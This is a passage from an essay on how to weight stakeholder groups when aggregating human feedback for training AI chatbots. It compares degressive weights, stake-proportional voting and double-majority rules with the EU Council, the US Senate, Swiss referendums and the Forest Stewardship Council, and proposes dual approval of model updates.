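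Refusing to take part also achieves less than it does in a union of states. A state that stays out of the EU is not bound by EU law as a member, but people who decline to rate answers may still be affected by the system. A group that does have something to withhold, such as speakers of a small language, might prefer payment or control over how the system behaves in their language to a larger say in answers to everyone else. A promised weight is also harder to verify than a promised number of seats, because annotators can't see the weights in a reward calculation unless the developer publishes them.

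### The objection from equal citizenship

All four reasons conflict with the principle that each citizen's vote should count the same. According to Müller, few democratic parliaments are as unequal as the European Parliament. He calculates that 15.3 per cent of its seats depart from a proportional allocation, and that his own square-root rule would raise that share to 24.3 per cent.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the objection legal force in its 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon. In a passage Müller quotes, the court held that the Union has no decision-making body able "to uniformly represent the will of the people", because a majority in Parliament may not represent a majority of citizens. According to Müller, the court concluded that the EU can't develop into a full parliamentary democracy and that Germany must always keep a national veto on key policies. The court thus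 accepted unequal seats, but only with limits on what the Parliament may decide.

The court's reasoning bears on what a company training a chatbot can claim, even though the company is not a legislature and its annotators are not citizens exercising a right. If the company uses degressive weights, it can't truthfully describe the result as what most people prefer. In the earlier example with group means, response Y won under square-root weights although 51.1 per cent of the population preferred X. The objection does not rule out degressive weights for a developer who openly pursues another aim, such as protecting particular groups from being ignored, and who can explain why a person in E should count three times as much as a person in A.

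### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse, a philosopher, and Fleurbaey, an economist, also reject equal power as a general rule. They propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, so people with nothing at stake should have no vote. In a national election everyone's stakes are roughly equal, so equal votes are appropriate. Residents should make the decisions about their own town, and each person should decide their own beliefs.

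Stakes measure how much a decision affects a person's interests. Strong feelings are not enough. Suppose 60 people each gain 1 unit if option X replaces option Y, and 40 people each lose 3. With equal votes X wins by 60 to 40. With votes in proportion to stakes Y wins by 120 to 60, and the group avoids a net loss. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version in which a person's weight in a choice between X and Y is

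weight = | f(I(X)) − f(I(Y)) |

I(X) is how well off a person would be under option X, and f rises more slowly as people become better off, so a given gain counts for more for someone badly off. If f is the square root, moving from 1 to 2 counts for 0.41 and moving from 9 to 10 counts for 0.16. When everyone votes for their own interest, the option with the larger sum of f(I) always wins the weighted vote. Each option has a single sum, so the results can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as majority labels can.

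The principle justifies unequal weights but not degressive ones. A small group may have a great deal at stake in one question and almost nothing in the next. Answers about a religious ritual matter most to those who practise it, whether they number 4 million or 36 million, while answers about how to boil an egg matter about equally to everyone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem requires new weights for every pair of options, which would be unworkable in a constitution. This is less impractical in training, where a developer could set rough weights by topic.

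Whether stakes call for extra weights depends on what the annotators' judgments already contain. If scores measured interests on a common scale, a size-proportional average would already be the sum that the theorem maximises, with f linear, and multiplying by stakes would count them twice. Choices between two responses record only which one a person prefers, and majority labels record even less, so weights would restore missing information in those cases. But real scores reflect people's feelings and how they use the scale as much as their interests, and annotators who knew that high stakes brought more weight could exaggerate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to take the size of each stake from a theory of justice and only its direction from the vote. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it lets the developer, or whoever else applies the theory, decide whose interests are large.

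Unequal participation sometimes produces a similar result without weights. A minority of 40 per cent with high stakes wins an equally weighted vote if more than a third of the indifferent majority stays at home. Paid annotation doesn't have this effect, because the number of comparisons a person completes depends more on speed and pay than on concern about the answers.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not extend their principle to competence. They think experts should influence a decision by persuading others, and that expertise gives them no right to represent other people's interests. They allow an exception when everyone wants the same thing and only knowledge differs. This situation is common in training. For example, doctors can reasonably count for more on whether an answer about drug doses is correct, but not on whether a patient should accept a painful treatment for a small chance of recovery.

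### A fixed list of groups

The EU treaties also fix the list of member states, and every degressive rule depends on having such a list of groups. Each voter casts one vote in one member state. A region that wanted its own minimum of six seats would first have to become a state and then win the approval of every existing member. No authority keeps a comparable list of stakeholder groups, and a developer can divide people by country, religion, age, language or occupation, or use an algorithm to group them by their answers.

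Under a rule with exponent α, a group that splits into m equal parts multiplies its total weight by

m¹⁻ᵅ

With the square-root rule, a group that splits into two equal halves increases its combined weight by 41 per cent, and one that splits into four equal parts doubles it. With the Power Compromise's exponent of 0.8095, splitting in two adds 14 per cent. Koriyama and colleagues' theory treats two halves that always agree as a single group, so they would gain nothing by splitting, but applying the theory requires knowing how the opinions of all the groups are correlated.

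Most people also belong to several stakeholder groups. If a developer adds up the weighted group means, a person's influence is the sum of their per-person weights in each group. Under the square-root rule, with populations in millions, someone who belongs only to A has a per-person weight of 1/6. Someone in A who also belongs to a religious community of 4 million has 1/6 + 1/2, four times as much. People therefore gain influence from each small group they belong to that the developer thought to include.

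Assigning each person to exactly one group prevents overlap but does not settle where the boundaries between groups should be. Suppose the developer has detailed statistics for A and divides it into nine regions of 4 million people, while B, C, D and E stay whole. With square-root weights, A's regions together hold 18 of 32 units, or 56 per cent. A has 40 per cent of the population and held 30 per cent of the weight as a single group. Dividing A would therefore give the largest group a majority under a rule meant to restrain it.

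## Two chambers and double majorities

Each weighting rule considered so far combines the claims of people and groups into a single count. A double majority counts people and groups separately, and a proposal must win both counts to pass. In the simplest version, a proposal needs the support of more than half of the people and more than half of the groups.

Groups A and B hold 67.8 per cent of the people but are only two of the five groups, so together they can block any proposal but cannot pass one without support from another group. Groups C, D and E are in the same position, because they are three of the five groups but hold only 32.2 per cent of the people. If the two sides disagree, the status quo remains.

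In a single count decided by simple majority, by contrast, either A and B or C, D and E can decide alone whatever the weights, unless the two camps tie exactly. A and B can do so with 53.9 per cent under blended weights that are half size-proportional and half group-equal, while C, D and E can do so under group-equal weights.

Requiring a majority of both groups and people also limits what a group can gain by splitting. If A's 36 million people split into nine groups of 4 million, they would make up nine of the 13 groups and could block any proposal. They still could not pass one alone, because they would have only 40 per cent of the people.

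### When one count can imitate two

With so few groups, a single count can give the same results as a double majority if it requires more than a simple majority. Suppose groups A to E have the same blended weights but a proposal needs 56 per cent of the total. A and B together have 53.9 per cent, and C, D and E have 46.1, so neither combination can pass a proposal. Across all combinations, the same ones win as under the double majority. Kurz and Napel (2015) note in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council* that any yes-or-no rule for five or fewer members is equivalent to some weighted vote when the members can be ranked by influence, as groups of different sizes can.

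The equivalence can fail with six members, and *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) gives an example that fits a double majority. Suppose two large groups, P and Q, each have 30 per cent of the people, and four small groups each have 10 per cent. A proposal needs at least half of the people and at least half of the groups.

- P and two small groups pass a proposal, with 50 per cent of the people and three groups.
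- Q and the other two small groups pass it in the same way.
- P and Q together fail, because they are only two groups.
- The four small groups together fail, because they have only 40 per cent of the people.

No single set of weights and one quota can give these results. The two winning coalitions together contain every group once, so the total weight would have to be at least twice the quota. But the two losing coalitions together also contain every group once, so the total would have to be less than twice the quota.

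Matching the voting rules of larger institutions can take many weighted counts. Kober and Weltge (2020) proved in *Improved lower bound on the dimension of the EU council's voting rules* that the rule in the Council of the European Union takes at least eight, all of which a proposal would have to win. Other mathematicians had shown that 24 are enough. The US federal legislative system needs two. The Council needs so many because its rule has an exception that lets a proposal pass with the support of nearly all states, whatever their population. If the counts can be joined by "or" as well as "and", three are enough for the Council's rule.

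### Congress and the Electoral College

At the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, delegates from large states wanted seats in Congress to follow population, while delegates from small states wanted every state to have an equal vote. Under the Connecticut Compromise, seats in the House of Representatives follow population, each state has two seats in the Senate, and a bill must pass both chambers. The convention adopted the plan by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided.

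In *Sizing Up the Senate*, the political scientists Lee and Oppenheimer regard the states' equal representation in the US Senate as a deal between opposing interests, not an application of a principle such as federalism or minority rights. This limits its value as a precedent, and the same is true of the bargain behind seats in the European Parliament.

The Senate gives small states a lot of power to block bills. Knight (2004), in *Legislative Representation, Bargaining Power, and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, calculates that Wyoming has over 70 times as many senators per person as California. The 26 smallest states, which elect a majority of the Senate, had under 18 per cent of the 50 states' population at the 2020 census. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so senators from the 21 smallest states, with about 11 per cent of the population, could stop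 them.

The Electoral College, which elects the president, gives each state as many electoral votes as it has members in both chambers combined. It therefore adds the two counts instead of requiring a majority in each. In 2000 George W. Bush won 30 states and 271 electoral votes, while the states and district that Al Gore won had 267. If each state and the District of Columbia had had two fewer electoral votes, Gore would have won by 225 to 211. Gore also won more votes nationwide, so a double majority of people and states would have elected neither candidate.

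A country needs a president, so its election method has to produce a winner, but it can usually manage without a particular new law. Blended weights therefore suit choices that have to be made promptly, while a double majority suits changes that can be delayed.

### The Council of the European Union

According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, ministers adopt about 80 per cent of EU legislation by a double majority. At least 55 per cent of member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. If the proposal does not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the threshold for states rises to 72 per cent (20 of 27).

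A proposal can also be blocked only if at least four states vote against it. If only three do, it passes even when the other 24 have less than 65 per cent of the population. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* explains that this stops a very small number of populous states from blocking decisions. In the 2014 figures that Kurz and Napel used, Germany, France and the United Kingdom had 41.6 per cent of the people in a union of 28, so without the four-state rule those three could have blocked a proposal on their own.

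Small states face no similar restriction. By the same figures, the 13 smallest states, which together hold 8.4 per cent of the population, could block a proposal. A double majority treats people and states symmetrically only if its thresholds do. Designers can shift power between large and small members by adjusting either threshold or the exceptions.

EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote* explains that opponents of a Council decision who fall short of a blocking minority can still ask for a postponement while ministers look for a solution, if they have at least 55 per cent of what a blocking minority requires. For the population test, that is a little over 19 per cent of the EU's people. Poland obtained this procedure as part of the deal in which it gave up its demand for square-root votes.

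Most laws also need a majority in the European Parliament, with its degressive seats. Amendments to Collado Jiménez and Nienaß's draft report call for considering seats and Council votes together, which makes sense for any system with several stages. If small groups already have a veto at one stage, extra weight at another gives them a second advantage, which needs its own justification.

### Swiss voters and cantons

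Changes to the Swiss constitution require a majority of voters in a referendum and a majority of cantons, the states of the Swiss federation. Each canton's vote goes the way most of its voters went. Six of the 26 cantons count for half a vote, so the cantons have 23 votes in total and a proposal needs at least 12. Uri and Zurich each have one vote, though Zurich has about forty times as many people.

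The popular and cantonal results have seldom differed. Several hundred referendums between 1866 and 2020 needed both majorities. Ten proposals won a majority of voters but not of cantons, and four won a majority of cantons but not of voters. A court later annulled one of those four votes. The table shows three of the 14 cases.

| Proposal | Voters in favour | Cantonal votes in favour, out of 23 |
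|---|---|---|
| Asylum restrictions, 2002 | 49.9% | 12.5 |
| Support for families, 2013 | 54.3% | 10 |
| Liability of Swiss companies for abuses abroad, 2020 | 50.7% | 8.5 |

All three proposals failed, but only the asylum restrictions would have failed if the popular vote alone had counted. The small number of disagreements probably understates the rule's effect, since politicians may soften or withhold proposals they expect the cantons to reject.

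The canton count uses block votes, so it discards the size of each canton's majority, as majority labels do. The count of voters keeps the size of the national majority, but a proposal must pass each count separately, so a large surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other.

### Three chambers in the Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993, certifies wood from responsibly managed forests. Its voting groups represent stakeholders instead of territories. Members belong to an environmental, social or economic chamber, each with a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from the global North and the global South each hold half of the voting weight. A motion needs a majority in every chamber.

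No part of this system counts people. If a hundred timber companies joined, they would change the balance inside the economic chamber, but environmental and social organisations would keep their two thirds of the votes and their vetoes. So one interest can't gain power over the others by recruiting more members or splitting an organisation into several.

The list of chambers now matters more than the weights, because an interest with its own chamber has a veto, while any other interest has to win a majority inside a chamber it shares. Indigenous peoples, for example, have an advisory committee but no chamber. Agreement would be harder to reach with five chambers holding vetoes than with three.

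Existing rules can also last a long time. For decades the organisation refused to certify most plantations on land converted from natural forest after November 1994, and members moved that date to the end of 2020 only in 2022. The three vetoes were not the only cause, since many members supported the old date on its merits, but a majority in one chamber was enough to keep it.

Requiring a motion to pass in every chamber is the closest precedent for stakeholder groups in AI training. One large difference is that annotators never meet. Supporters of a motion that fails in one chamber can negotiate and rewrite it, but the developer would have to find the compromise for annotators.

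### Federal money and the Senate

Over-represented states may use their position to get more money as well as to block bills. Lee and Oppenheimer found that less populous states received more federal money per person. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a large new test of this pattern.

Clemens and Veuger (2021), in *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, studied four relief laws that sent roughly $900 billion to state and local governments. Across the four laws, one more senator or representative per million residents in a state predicted $670 more aid per resident. Montana, with about 1 million people and three members of Congress at the time, had one more member per million than Arkansas, with about 3 million people and six members.

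The result hardly changed when they accounted for each state's lost tax revenue, unemployment, fall in income, usual public spending and federal land. They estimate that equal representation would have shifted about $30 billion, or roughly 3 per cent of the aid, away from small states. Much of the advantage came from formulas that guaranteed every state a minimum sum, the financial equivalent of base seats. However, the study compares different states at one time, and representation per person depends almost entirely on how small a state is. This means anything else that makes aid to small states more expensive or more generous could produce the same pattern.

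That problem is serious in older work. In *Why Do Small States Receive More Federal Money?*, Larcinese, Rizzo and Testa examined federal spending in 48 states from 1978 to 2002. Using a standard method, they found a strong link between Senate seats per person and spending, but it was strongest for payments such as pensions, which politicians can hardly direct to particular states, and absent for defence spending. They attribute this to budgets adjusting slowly, so when a state's population grows fast, its senators per person and money per person both fall. When they separated growth from size, the small-state advantage shrank substantially and remained only in defence.

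Knight made a better comparison by using the House as a benchmark. He studied 37,336 projects that Congress wrote into spending bills for 1995 to 2003, and for many of them he knew which chamber had sponsored the project. Small states did better in Senate-sponsored projects than in House-sponsored ones. Any general feature of small states should affect both chambers, so the difference points to the Senate's equal seats. A state with 10 per cent more senators per person received about 5.4 per cent more project money per person, but only 0.5 per cent more federal spending of all kinds. Most spending follows rules that individual senators can't easily change.

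Two mechanisms account for over 80 per cent of the advantage that Knight measured. Small states have more seats per person on the committees that write the bills. They are also cheap allies for a senator seeking votes, because a small total sum can satisfy them. Knight also describes an even clearer case, from research by Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder on American state legislatures. After the Supreme Court's 1962 decision in *Baker v. Carr*, legislatures that had represented counties equally had to allocate seats by population, and about $7 billion a year moved from counties that had been over-represented to those that had been under-represented.

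The evidence is therefore good that equal seats steer money that legislators can allocate freely, and weak that they steer the whole budget.

### Deadlock

If groups A to E vote as blocks, there are 16 ways to divide them into two sides. Under the double majority, neither side can win in three of these: A and B against the rest, A and C against the rest, and A and D against the rest. In the last case, each side has exactly half of the people.

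The Council's thresholds are much harder to meet. Kurz and Napel counted all 268 million ways 28 states could have voted, and a proposal would have passed in 11.3 per cent of them. The figure assumes random voting, so it measures how strict the rule is and does not predict how often proposals fail. Governments negotiate before they vote, and the Commission has little reason to propose a law it expects to lose.

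Researchers disagree about whether political differences between two chambers cause deadlock. The political scientist Sarah Binder measured how much of the American political agenda between 1947 and 1996 ended without a law, and concluded that Congress failed to legislate more often when the House and Senate were further apart politically. Fang-Yi Chiou and Lawrence Rothenberg later repeated the analysis with scores designed to compare members of the two chambers and found no such effect. Two chambers with similar opinions rarely obstruct each other, as the Swiss figures also suggest, but it is uncertain how much delay they cause when they differ.

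### Dual approval of model updates

A developer could apply a double majority to changes in an AI system. The developer trains a candidate version, asks people from every group to compare its answers with those of the current version, and adopts it only if it improves both the average over people and the average over groups. If p is a group's population and g is the average change that its members report, the two conditions are

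sum of (p × g) / sum of p > 0

sum of g / number of groups > 0

The same test could apply to a written principle for a chatbot. Unlike group-aware consensus, it would include a separate count of people.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list other decisions that could go to a vote: whether to build a system for a given purpose, which data to collect, how to label them, which type of model to use and which objective to train it on. They add that the weights of stakeholder groups may need to differ between these stages, and that the weights should also be set democratically, for example through a council advised by experts. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. These decisions resemble legislation more than reward averaging does, because each has a limited number of options and doesn't have to be made immediately.

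The table shows four possible updates for groups A to E. Blended weights count the two averages equally.

| Change for A, B, C, D, E | Average over people | Average over groups | Blended average | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1, −1, −1 | +0.36 | −0.20 | +0.08 | 2 |
| −1, −1, +1, +1, +1 | −0.36 | +0.20 | −0.08 | 3 |
| +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.71 | +0.20 | +0.46 | 3 |
| +5, −1, −1, −1, −1 | +1.40 | +0.20 | +0.80 | 1 |

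Blended weights would adopt the update in the first row, and dual approval would reject it. Both would adopt the update in the last row, although four of the five groups lose, because A's large gain outweighs their losses in both averages. The political rules described above count groups instead of averaging them, and a count would reject that update four to one. Counting protects better against a group that has strong preferences or uses a wider scale, but it treats a tiny loss like a huge one, so the developer has to decide which problem is worse.

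Dual approval has one clear advantage over a blend. The developer does not have to defend a 50:50 mixture of the two averages over an 80:20 one, because an update that improves both averages also improves every mixture of them. But an update can pass both tests and still fail with square-root weights, for example if it raises A's average by 3.8 points and E's by 6.3 but lowers C's by 10. Middle-sized groups have too few people to sway one average and no unusually high weight per person in the other. Poland had a similar complaint about the Council's double majority.

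Small groups are also easy to satisfy. The first update in the table would pass both tests if the developer added something that E's 4 million people value at slightly more than 1 point. C and D would still lose. A proposer in the Senate gains votes from small states in the same way, but here the developer writes every proposal. To prevent this, the developer could require a separate test for each unrelated change and let people outside the company propose updates.

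### What counts as the status quo

Dual approval compares a proposal with what already exists, so the starting point matters a great deal. If annotators reject an update, the chatbot keeps answering as before, just as the old law stays in force when a legislature rejects a bill. Refusing to answer contested prompts is not neutral either, since some groups will like refusals more than others do.

Suppose A and B rate response X one point above response Y, the other groups rate Y one point above X, and the current system gives X 80 per cent of the time because most of its early annotators came from A and B. An update towards Y lowers the average rating over people, and an update towards X lowers the average over groups, so the system stays at 80 per cent even though that figure never passed either test. If the early annotators had produced 30 per cent, it would stay at 30.

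The order of proposals can matter just as much. Suppose update P would be 3 points better for A and B and 1 point better for everyone else, while update Q would be 1 point better for A and B and 3 points better for everyone else. Either would pass against the current version. But replacing P with Q would reduce the average over people, and replacing Q with P would reduce the average over groups, so the developer would keep whichever it tested first.

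One remedy is to compare several candidates at once. Another is to make approvals expire, so a contested principle lapses after, say, a year unless majorities on both counts renew it. The developer must then specify what replaces it. Whichever camp prefers the replacement can refuse to renew the principle, so an expiry date transfers the veto to that camp but does not remove it.

The developer also needs a rule for deadlock. If blended weights settle every deadlock, A and B have no reason to compromise, because they win with 53.9 per cent when talks fail. A fair lottery between the two camps' preferred options removes that advantage, and both camps gain from any compromise that each values above the average of the two options. Postponement, as in the EU Council, helps only if someone is working on a compromise in the meantime.

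### Small steps and single decisions

Training changes a model in many thousands of small steps, and a developer might think of applying the two tests to every step. Each average has a gradient, the direction of change that raises it fastest. Unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some step raises both averages. Training could continue in this way until no such step remained. If both gradients are still non-zero at that point, they are exactly opposed, which means that for some mixture λ between 0 and 1

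λ × (gradient for people) + (1 − λ) × (gradient for groups) = 0

This is also the condition for a system that no small step can improve under blended weights with mixture λ. If dual approval is applied continuously, training therefore ends where some set of blended weights could have ended. The developer doesn't choose λ, but it still affects the result, and the starting point and path of training determine it. The two tests make more sense for a limited number of separate decisions that people can examine and reject individually.

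Each decision then needs reliable measurements. Suppose 2,000 people from each of groups A to E say whether they prefer the new version, and the update makes no difference to anyone. It will still appear to improve both averages 41 per cent of the time by chance, so a developer who tests many useless updates will adopt a lot of them. The usual precaution is to require each average to exceed zero by about 1.6 standard errors, which limits false approvals to 5 per cent on either test. But an update that 51 per cent of people in every group prefer then passes both tests just under half the time. Strict tests therefore add to the status quo's advantage, although using more annotators reduces it.

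No published experiment appears to have compared a double majority with blended weights on a trained model. PRISM links people's ratings to their countries, so a researcher could use it for a first comparison. They could test a series of candidate updates under both rules and record how many each rule adopts, which groups gain, and how much the result depends on the starting model and the order of proposals. Without such a test, the advice for developers rests on the arithmetic above and on evidence from institutions whose members could bargain.
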